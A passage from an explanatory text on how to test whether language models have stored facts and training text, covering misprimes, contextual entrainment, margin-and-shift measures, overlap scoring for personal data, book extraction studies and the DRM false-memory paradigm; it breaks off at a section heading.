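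Even a large person-specific gain may reflect a general association between Lindgren and Sweden rather than the fact that she was born there. People whose birthplace differs from the country they are known for make better test items. Freddie Mercury, the singer of the British band Queen, was born in Zanzibar. A general association with Britain would favour "England" or "London" after "Freddie Mercury was born in". If a model gives "Zanzibar" a much higher probability after his name than after comparable invented names, it has probably stored his birthplace.

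## Priming: how words earlier in the prompt shift the answer

An evaluator can also put a word in front of a question without changing the question itself. BERT-large correctly completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with "Moscow". When Kassner and Schütze put "Kiev?" before the sentence, BERT answered "Kiev". Psychologists use the term "prime" for a word that changes the response to what comes after it, and a misprime is a prime that points to a wrong answer. BERT may have barely stored Alexine's birthplace, or it may have treated the extra word as information. To choose between these explanations, an evaluator needs to know roughly how much a prime can change an answer by itself.

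### Priming in people

In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students pairs of letter strings. The students pressed "yes" if both strings were English words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were common associates, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. Others combined the same words differently, as in BREAD and DOCTOR, so the length or familiarity of the words could not explain a difference in speed. The students took 855 milliseconds on average to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unassociated one. Eleven of the 12 were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs.

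Meyer and Schvaneveldt offered two explanations. Retrieving one word might partly excite its neighbours in memory, making them easier to retrieve next. Or memory might work like a magnetic tape, on which nearby items take less time to reach. They could not tell from their data which was right, but the first became the standard account, known as spreading activation.

Researchers still dispute whether spreading activation explains priming. In *A double prime test of spreading activation in semantic priming*, participants saw two primes and then decided which of two similar words, such as "war" and "wax", was the target. The primes were either unrelated to both words or each related to a different one ("soldier" and "candle"). If priming works by spreading activation, participants should do better with the related primes, since one of them always fits the target. Four experiments with 94 participants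 found no such advantage, and the researchers concluded that primes bias the decision without changing what is active in memory. Similarly, when the prime "Kiev?" changes BERT's answer, the change doesn't show whether the prime affected recall or only the final choice.

Neely (1977), in *Semantic Priming and Retrieval from Lexical Memory*, separated an automatic effect from one that depends on expectation. Participants read a category name, then judged whether a string of letters was a word. They knew that after BODY the word would usually name part of a building, such as "door". When the letters followed the category name by only 250 milliseconds, people recognised "heart" faster after BODY than after a neutral row of Xs, although they had no reason to expect it, and BODY had no effect on "door". At 700 milliseconds, BODY made them faster at "door" and slower at "heart". Association therefore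 works quickly and without intention, while expectation takes longer to build and slows the response to anything unexpected. Without the row of Xs as a baseline, Neely could not have told whether a prime helped one word or hindered the other.

### What has no counterpart in a model

A language model does about the same amount of computation for its next token whichever token it produces, so it has no reaction time in this sense, and researchers compare probabilities instead. A prime also doesn't decay with time, and only the amount of text between the prime and the question can change. Neely's method depended on varying the delay, so researchers can't apply it directly to a model, although comparing random words with meaningful ones makes a similar distinction.

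The tasks also differ. The students in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiment recognised words they were shown, and the primes changed how quickly they did so. A model given a cloze prompt has to supply the word itself, so a prime can change its answer.

### Misprimes in front of LAMA's sentences

Kassner and Schütze applied the idea to LAMA in the same 2019 paper in which they added "not" to its sentences. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost with each of four kinds of misprime. The test included 7,034 facts from many-to-one relations, in which many subjects share an answer, and 386 facts about birthplaces.

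| Misprime | Example | Loss, many-to-one relations | Loss, birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in" | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Right answer to another question about the same relation | "Somalia? Munich is located in" | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in" | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?", then remarks such as "Good to know.", then the question | 41.2 | 98.4 |

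Misprimes did more damage when they were more plausible as answers. Even twenty intervening sentences undid less than a third of the damage on the many-to-one relations and almost none of it on birthplaces.

Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT relied mainly on matching the prompt to similar text, and that it recalled almost none of the birthplaces. The second claim is stronger than the figures support. The third kind of misprime deliberately names a strong competing answer, and a count of changed answers does not show how close BERT already was to choosing it. Kassner and Schütze also assumed that a person would ignore the misprimes, but they did not test any people. The test also gave BERT no way to leave the blank unfilled. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its procedure works on any model that reports probabilities.

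### When a related prime helps

Neely's participants needed a neutral prime for comparison, whereas Kassner and Schütze compared misprimed questions with questions that had no prime at all. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, always put some word in front and changed only whether it was related. To test whether "airplane" makes "pilot" more likely in "I want to become a", they compared it with "table". Their measure uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in base 2, which is higher for less expected words. For a target word T, a related prime R, an unrelated prime U and a sentence C,

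facilitation = surprisal(T | U, C) − surprisal(T | R, C).

A positive value means that the related prime made the target more likely than the unrelated one did.

They took 2,112 sets of a target word and its primes from a large collection of human priming experiments. They placed each target in ten sentences that ranged from very open to very predictable, and in the neutral frame "the last word of this sentence is". To measure predictability, they averaged the probability of the most expected word over the two BERT models. This average is a model-based version of cloze probability.

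Related primes helped mainly when the sentence left the answer open. Their effect was largest in the neutral frame and shrank as the sentences became more predictable, and in predictable sentences a related prime often hurt. One sentence described a young artist who spent many hours a day doing something, and the target was "painting". After the unrelated prime "champagne", BERT-large gave "painting" a probability of 0.79. After the related prime "drawing", it gave "painting" 0.10 and "drawing" 0.88. The facilitation was log₂(0.10 / 0.79), or about −3.0, so the related prime made the target about eight times less likely.

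"Drawing" fits the gap, so BERT may just have repeated it. "Pork" fits less well between eggs and toast in a breakfast, yet it lowered the probability of "bacon" from 0.78 to no more than 0.03 and made other foods more likely. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a related prime will help the right answer, because it may make the whole topic more likely, including a competing answer.

### Contextual entrainment

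A word can also become more likely because it appears in the prompt, even when it has nothing to do with the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* names this tendency contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu define it with the same log-probability difference used to measure the effect of any cue, log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q), where w is a token in the context c placed before the question q. A model shows entrainment if the difference is positive on average. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports tests on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with four types of context, placed here before the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

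| Type | Context | Token that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The first three types of context all raised the probability of the token they contained, in every model. Without the context, these tokens typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply them by 10 to 100, an increase of 2.3 to 4.6 in log-probability. The researchers call the effect mechanistic because no fact or grammatical pattern links "Promotion" to mangoes.

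Meaning still affects the size of the effect. The false statement about bananas raised "green" more than the true one raised "white", even though neither was about mangoes. Context can also improve an answer. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When the same prompt followed a statement that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

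Even a hundredfold rise in a token's probability often leaves the answer unchanged. A token that starts at 0.00001 reaches only 0.001, far too low to displace a right answer that has a high probability. Entrainment matters most when the repeated word was already a likely alternative, as "Kiev" was for Alexine's birthplace.

### Switching off attention heads

The researchers then searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B for the ones that produce the effect. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model predicts the next one. For each relation, such as countries and their capitals, the researchers attached an adjustable switch to every head. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the right token and the distracting one, with a penalty for switching off many heads, then tested them on facts not used in that training.

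They found between 30 and 110 such heads per relation, roughly 3 to 10% of the total, including 36 for capitals. When the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" preceded a question about Nigeria's capital, Berlin and Moscow ranked second and fourth among the model's answers. With the 36 heads turned off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across the test questions about capitals, the distracting token ranked 1,757th on average without any context, 38th with it, and 1,290th with the context but with the heads turned off. Turning off the heads lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than about 3 percentage points.

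The training rewarded a wider gap between right and distracting tokens, so a wider gap is not surprising in itself. The gap hardly changed on questions without a context, which is better evidence that the heads matter mainly when there is something distracting to copy. Different relations produced different sets of heads, so the experiment did not find a single copying mechanism that an evaluator could remove before testing any fact.

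### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu extended the measure to whole sentences in June 2026, using 26 models from seven families. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France." before a question about Tokyo, then measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the statement as its answer:

entrainment = (1 / |c|) × Σᵢ [log π(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − log π(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)],

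where |c| is the number of tokens in the statement. They applied the same formula to answers that were not in the context and called the result distraction. The name is slightly misleading, because it covers any change in an answer's probability, including a rise in that of a good answer.

Sentence-level entrainment generally fell as models grew, while distraction rose. In one test with statements of opinion, entrainment in Alibaba's Qwen3 models fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, meaning that a repeated token became about 50 times as likely on average in the smallest model and just under 30 times as likely in the largest. The log-probability of an answer that agreed with the context but did not repeat it rose by 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. Liu and Chu infer that small models rely more on repeating words, and large ones more on the context's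 topic and style.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured single tokens in older model families. From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the boost from a false statement about the fact in question fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu, by contrast, found that entrainment by false statements increased slightly with size. The two studies measured different things, and a model can become less likely to give a false answer as its next word while becoming more likely to repeat the whole false sentence. Liu and Chu did not test random words, so it is still unknown whether the largest current models copy them more than small ones do.

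These changes in probability also affected the models' written answers. Liu and Chu tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 74.1% on the questions alone, 55.9% after a true statement about something else and 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question. Instruction tuning reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it. The false statement lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, and that of the instruction-tuned version from 79.2% to 55.3%.

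Unlike the earlier researchers, Liu and Chu found heads that mattered for many relations. Switching off a shared set of 2 to 4% of the heads reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number at random left it at 2.01. They say these heads control entrainment, although about half of it remained. Switching off a separate set for each relation removed nearly all of it, but lowered accuracy on questions without a context by 6.8 points. With the shared heads off, accuracy on questions with a context rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%. The intact models scored 77.5% without a context, so copying through these heads explains only part of the drop in accuracy that a context causes.

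### Margin and shift

All these experiments describe how much a prime does to a model in general. To find out how firmly a model holds one particular answer, an evaluator can compare the effect of a misprime with the lead that the answer had before. Let r be the right answer to a question q and w a wrong one. The margin is

m = log π(r | q) − log π(w | q).

With a misprime p in front of the question, the margin becomes

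m′ = log π(r | p, q) − log π(w | p, q).

The shift caused by the misprime is s = m − m′. The wrong answer overtakes the right one when s is greater than m.

Kassner and Schütze published the log-probabilities needed to calculate this shift for several of their examples. For Alexine's birthplace, BERT-large gave "Moscow" −1.2 and "Kiev" −1.6, a margin of 0.4, so it assigned Moscow about 1.5 times the probability of Kiev. When "Kiev?" came before the sentence, Moscow had −6.1 and Kiev about 0, which changed the margin to −6.1, a shift of 6.5.

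For "A beagle is a type of", "dog" had a log probability of −0.1 and "pigeon" −4.1, making "dog" about 55 times as likely. Putting the misprime "Pigeon?" before the prompt changed these to −1.3 and −1.4, which cut the lead of "dog" by 3.9, to 0.1. The published figures have only one decimal place, so the true lead may have been almost zero.

The table adds BERT's answer to "Birds can" and the average for questions about capitals from *Llama See, Llama Do*. The capitals row uses the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two raw scores equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so the margins are on the same scale.

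| Right answer and rival | Margin before | Margin after | Shift | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, Kiev | 0.4 | −6.1 | 6.5 | Yes |
| fly, talk | 2.3 | −2.3 | 4.6 | Yes |
| dog, pigeon | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | No |
| Right capital, capital named in the context (Llama-3.1-8B) | 10.76 | 7.69 | 3.07 | No |

A simple count of changed answers would treat the last two rows as equal successes, but BERT's preference for "dog" had almost disappeared, while Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the right capitals was still strong. It would also hide the difference between the first two rows. A very small shift would have been enough to change Moscow to Kiev, whereas "fly" started with a substantial lead.

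Kukreja and colleagues report the same quantity with the opposite sign, as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the distractor's. A true but distracting statement on the same subject shifted it by an average of 5.71 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 0.55 in the largest. For random words, the shift grew from 0.73 in the smallest model to 2.18 in the largest.

Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate a margin by asking the question many times. If 60 of 100 answers are "Moscow" and 40 are "Kiev", the margin is about log(60 / 40), or 0.41. The method is less useful when a model strongly favors one answer. If the other answer never appears in 100 attempts, the evaluator learns only that the margin is probably large.

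A name or a template can produce a large margin even if the model has not stored the fact. As with the probabilities for Lindgren, the evaluator has to compare the margin with those for invented people with similar names.

### When yielding to a prime is reasonable

A model that yields to a prime may still know the right answer, just as it may when it yields to a user's incorrect suggestion. People put text before a question so that the model will use it. Someone who writes "Kiev?" before a sentence about a birthplace may be proposing an answer, so using it is a reasonable way for a model trained to continue text to complete the sentence. In the Argentine example, the same tendency improves the answer.

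The objection holds for plausible misprimes but does not explain the effect of random ones. "Dinosaurs?" is no reason to change an answer about where Munich is, yet random words like it lowered BERT's score by 22.1 points on the many-to-one relations. Only the other 37.8 points lost to the most plausible misprimes could reflect a sensible use of the context, and some of that loss may have come from copying.

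To separate these effects, an evaluator can test each fact with several primes of the same form. For Alexine, the neutral prime "Question?" would show how an extra word changes the margin between Moscow and Kiev. "Calculator?" would show whether an unrelated word changes it more. "Ukraine?" is related to Kiev without naming it, so any further shift would come from association. This last test matters because BERT, when given "Microsoft?" before a prompt about Lexus, ranked both Microsoft and Google above the right answer, Toyota, although Google was not in the prompt.

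If "Kiev?" shifts the margin more than "Ukraine?", the model could be copying the word or treating it as a suggestion. The sentence "My train leaves from Kiev." names the city without proposing it as a birthplace, so a shift after that sentence is harder to defend as a reasonable response. The comparison prompt should be the same sentence about another city. The prompts should also match in grammar. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven openly available models a sentence with a phrase such as "gave a toy to a man", followed by the start of a second sentence. The models tended to reuse the structure of the first sentence, especially when the second began with a noun from it.

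Subtracting one shift from another assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. Misra and colleagues found that the same kind of prime could help in an open sentence and hurt in a predictable one. It is safer to compare facts whose margins are similar without a prime, and to include invented subjects. If "Kiev?" shifts the margin equally for Alexine and for invented Russians, the test has not shown that stored knowledge resists the prime. If the model still answers "Moscow" for Alexine but readily changes its answer for the invented people, it has probably stored where Alexine was born. If its answer changes in both cases, the test is inconclusive.

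## Recited training text: controlling for what the prompt already reveals

The tests above ask for answers of a word or two, which a model can often guess. A long passage is much harder to guess, so a model that continues a passage word for word seems to have stored it. In the usual test, an evaluator splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the second part (the suffix) exactly. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the accepted minimum length for the suffix.

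The length of the suffix matters because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable to a model that has not seen it.

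A model can sometimes produce the right text without having memorized it. It can continue a numbered list it has never seen by counting. The prompt may also contain the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case using a chat version of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The model was asked to repeat 3,000 texts from that data and 3,000 other texts. It succeeded equally often on both sets, so success was not evidence of memory.

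### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia, a family of open models, can reproduce. Each passage has a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix.

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, web-page boilerplate, scripture |
| Reconstruction | A short repeated phrase or a series of rising numbers | Chapter indexes, numbered lines of code |
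| Recollection | Everything else | Legal and religious texts that vary slightly from copy to copy |

Recitation accounted for most of the reproduced passages at every model size. Recollection's share grew from 4.5% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.3% in the largest (12 billion), while reconstruction barely increased. The categories also helped predict which passages a model would reproduce.

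The rules describe only the text, however, not how the model processed it. Recollection covers every passage that doesn't fit the other two rules, so it can include predictable passages whose pattern is neither a repetition nor a count. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, therefore tested whether the categories match differences inside the model. They trained small neural networks to identify a passage's category from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Their measure, F1, is high only if the classifier finds most of a category's passages and seldom assigns other passages to it. They judged each taxonomy by its lowest-scoring category.

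The recite, reconstruct, recollect taxonomy, with a fourth class for passages the model could not reproduce, scored 64.7% and was weakest on recollection. A simpler taxonomy scored 89.0% with three classes: passages the model could not reproduce; "guess", for passages where the prefix largely determines the suffix; and "recall", for the rest.

Four classes are harder to tell apart than three. Dentan and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores so that random choice gets 0%, which turns 89.0% into 83.6% and 64.7% into about 53%. The simpler taxonomy still scores much higher, but its new definition of guessing contributes little. Three classes with the old definition of reconstruction scored 87.7%, so most of the gain came from merging recitation with recollection. The result also doesn't show that the models had failed to store the "guess" passages. Repetition in a text leaves a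 pattern in the attention weights, and a classifier could recognise that pattern whether or not the model had memorized the passage.

### Scoring the overlap between prompt and answer

Email addresses make the problem easy to see, because many of them contain their owner's name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that reproducing a personal detail is evidence of memory only if the prompt reveals little of it. Their method, Cue-Resistant Memorization, gives each item an overlap score:

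overlap = length of the longest common substring / length of the target.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target share. Luo and colleagues first convert the text to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they also drop the ending, such as ".org", and find the longest run separately for the parts before and after the @ sign. The address's score is the combined length of the two runs divided by the total number of characters in the two parts.

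Suppose a prompt contains only the invented name Marta Lindqvist. The table gives the scores for four invented addresses. In each case, the name shares no run of two or more letters with "example".

| Target | Longest run before the @ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| marta.lindqvist@example.org | martalindqvist (14 of 14) | (14 + 1) / 21 = 0.71 |
| m.lindqvist@example.org | lindqvist (9 of 10) | (9 + 1) / 17 = 0.59 |
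| lindqvist.marta@example.org | lindqvist (9 of 14) | (9 + 1) / 21 = 0.48 |
| nightowl1974@example.org | a single letter (1 of 12) | (1 + 1) / 19 = 0.11 |

The hit rate at a threshold τ is the share of items with an overlap below τ that the model reproduces exactly. A low threshold leaves only items that the prompt hardly reveals.

Luo and colleagues collected nearly 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number in 32 languages. All came from mC4, the public collection of web text used to train the mGPT models they tested, which have up to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt was the 100 tokens that came before the detail in the training text, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was much higher for hits than for misses:

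| Detail | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The hit rate was close to zero in every language for items with an overlap below 0.5. Luo and colleagues read the phone numbers the models got right and found that the prompt often contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two.

Prompts that gave a person's name instead of the original text succeeded even less often. The largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of them. Of those 172 correct addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which closely resembled the person's name. The few phone numbers the models recovered were all in Russian, and each prompt included an email address that contained the digits.

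### What the low-overlap rule discards and misses

The fall in the hit rate does not by itself prove that the high-overlap hits were guesses. A model has to store more to reproduce "nightowl1974" than to reproduce an address that repeats its owner's name, so even a model that had memorized some addresses of both kinds would probably do worse on addresses that don't repeat the name.

The rule also discards items that are both guessable and memorized, as did the filters that removed guessable names from LAMA. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude Marta Lindqvist's address from the test even if it had appeared on a thousand web pages.

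The overlap score also misses some cues. Reversing the order of the names lowers it from 0.71 to 0.48, although the address is about as easy to guess. The score can also miss a name written in a different alphabet. The largest model's one hit on a Belarusian email address had an overlap of 0.00, meaning the prompt and the address shared no characters, but the prompt was presumably in Cyrillic and could still have contained the owner's name.

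Other low-overlap hits look more like memory. Luo and colleagues write that the models reproduced phone numbers only at high overlap, but their detailed results for the largest model include an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. These are two cases among tens of thousands, but they are the kind of evidence the method was designed to find.

The best support for Luo and colleagues' conclusion is a comparison that does not depend on the threshold. They repeated the test on 16,826 further examples, after removing any whose email address appeared in the training data. The hit rate rose with overlap in almost exactly the same way for these unseen addresses as for those in the training data. If training had made many of the addresses easier to reproduce, the models should have done better on them than on unseen addresses with the same overlap. But with hit rates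 of around 1%, Luo and colleagues could have missed a small difference.

This comparison suggests that the overlap score is better used to match seen and unseen items than to discard the guessable ones. If a model reproduces 50% of the high-overlap addresses from its training data and 30% of equally guessable unseen ones, training accounts for about 20 percentage points, though the test doesn't show which addresses the model remembered. This is the same idea as subtracting a baseline from the probability of an answer.

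The results for mGPT may not hold for other models. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained partly on emails from the energy company Enron. Its average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a narrower gap than in mGPT. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 14% of IP addresses in full. That is far above mGPT's rate for email addresses, but some IP addresses appear on so many web pages that they are easy to guess.

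### Text the model never saw

A comparison with unseen text works for any kind of passage if the two sets are otherwise alike. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens. The false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so there were fewer matches, but nearly all of them were good evidence of memorization.

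The same comparison can be used to judge a single passage. The evaluator scores the passage by the probability that the model gives its suffix, does the same for N unseen passages, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If 4 of 99 unseen passages score at least as high as the one in question, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The evaluator concludes that the model memorized the passage only if p is at or below a threshold chosen in advance. A higher p does not show that the model failed to store the passage, since another prompt might have led the model to recite it.

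This method is more reliable when the training text and the unseen text are similar. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Enron emails, which were in the training data, with emails from a 2007 spam collection, which were not. Office messages and spam differ in style and vocabulary, so a gap in the results could partly reflect how predictable each kind of email is. Passages from the same encyclopedia with different dates are a closer match.

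Evaluators also need to decide what counts as unseen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-copies in the data, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share of passages completed fell to about 1%. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore treat a passage as unseen only if the training data contains neither an exact copy nor a near-copy.

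Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without the same item, so there is no need to search for a matching text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained hundreds of models to estimate it, but *TRAP* (2026) points out that one pair of models, trained on different random halves of the data, gives an estimate that is correct on average. The estimate from a single pair is noisy, so it is more useful for averaging over many passages than for judging a single passage.

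Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, applied the same logic to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on the same text with added passages, including made-up biographies. They randomly chose how many copies of each passage to insert, from none to 256. When a biography had been inserted 16 times, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography. Its accuracy was much lower if the prompt gave only the name.

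These results show that a model smaller than the largest mGPT can memorize personal details if they appear often enough in its training data. They also show that a prompt can help a model retrieve a detail without revealing it, so a helpful prompt is not always a flaw in the test. For example, a person's birthplace and nationality do not reveal which university they attended.

The same number of copies had less effect when the model was trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them.

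In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with paraphrases. When there were many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered details from a name alone better after training on paraphrases than after training on identical copies. Word-for-word recitation is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has stored a fact in a form it can use.

### Whole books

The strongest evidence of large-scale memorization comes from books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Every 10 characters through each book, they gave the model the previous 50 tokens and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50.

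Averages hid large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.4%.

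Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used two controls to check that the prefixes alone did not reveal the suffixes. They ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training, with prefixes of up to 800 tokens. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came near the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only famous quotations in the book, such as verses from the King James Bible. The prefixes were therefore not enough for a model to guess 50 tokens of ordinary prose.

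Model size also affects how much a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's book, but the 8-billion-parameter version had memorized far less. A study of contact details in mGPT therefore can't show how much of a widely circulated text a larger model has memorized.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with one taken from a newer book by the same author. For each pair of books, they used the highest probability the model gave to any suffix in the newer, unseen book, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so the model seems to have stored much more of it than ordinary sampling could extract.

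Some high figures for books are less well supported. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models given extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who has published rival measures, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words and that its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. The study excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can assemble a matching phrase from words scattered through the prompt. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". Luo and colleagues' overlap score has the same weakness because it also detects only unbroken runs of words.

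The study did not run its test on books published after the models' training, so nobody can tell how much of the coverage came from such matches. In 24 of its 243 results, it reported coverage of 20–51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the target passage. The longest match was about 460 words, which a summary cannot explain. Cooper's objections therefore undermine the coverage figures, but the long matches are still good evidence that the models had memorized parts of some books.

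Another approach is to ask for a short answer and remove cues from the prompt. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name-cloze test, in which the model sees a short passage from a novel with a character's name hidden and no other names in it. Someone who doesn't know the book can do little better than guess a common name.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues list this study among those that rely on short matches and make no comparison with unseen text. The criticism is weaker here than for a 10-token ending, because readers can seldom work out a character's name from ordinary prose. It still matters for famous books, though. If a passage describes a school for wizards, "Harry" is a good guess even for a model that has never seen the passage, because it could have learned the name from a film review. Evaluators could estimate how often such guesses are right by running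 the test on new novels in the same series, and could make guessing harder by hiding the names of minor characters.

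## False-memory tests: related lures, invented items and response bias

Most of the tests described so far require a model to produce something, such as a birthplace or the rest of a passage. In a recognition test, the model only has to answer whether it has encountered an item before. The test must include foils, which are items the model has not encountered, because otherwise a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. Psychologists have long known that a well-chosen foil can fool people, and their best-known experiment on this uses only lists of common words.

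### The word missing from the list

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese published 36 lists, each containing the 12 words most strongly associated with a word that was not on the list. The list for "needle" included thread, pin, eye and sewing. Some lists reliably led people to recall the missing word, which is called the critical lure. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) revived the method, now known as the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) paradigm. A DRM experiment never mentions the lure before the test, whereas in experiments on misleading questions, a question asked after an event suggests the wrong detail.

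In the first of two experiments, 36 students listened to six lists at one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down 40% of the lures, about the same rate as for words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words appeared on only 14% of the lists, so the students were not guessing freely.

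They then rated 42 words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old".

| Type of word | Called old | Sure it was old | Sure it was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | Near 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated | 2% | Near 0% | 80% |

Some students had written down a lure before they saw it on this test, which may have made it more familiar. But in a second experiment with 24 longer lists, students again accepted lures about as often as words they had heard. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* reports that people accept lures even after being warned to avoid them. The choice of lists matters more. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found that some misled people much more often than others.

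### Association and gist

Psychologists have two main explanations, which *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* describes as compatible. One extends the spreading-activation account of priming. Each of the words bed, rest and dream partly activates "sleep", and at the test people mistake the resulting familiarity for having heard the word. Deese's results fit this account. The more readily a list's words brought the lure to mind, the more often people recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87. Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, found that only the strength of the associations from the list's words to the lure mattered, not the strength of those from the lure to the words.

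According to the other explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, people store two records of an experience at once. As *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete pictures* explains, a verbatim trace holds the surface details of particular items, and a gist trace holds their meaning. "Sleep" matches the gist of its list, so someone who has kept the gist but lost the exact words may accept it. Words that bring "sleep" to mind are usually related to it in meaning too, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart with ordinary lists.

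### Word lists in a model's prompt

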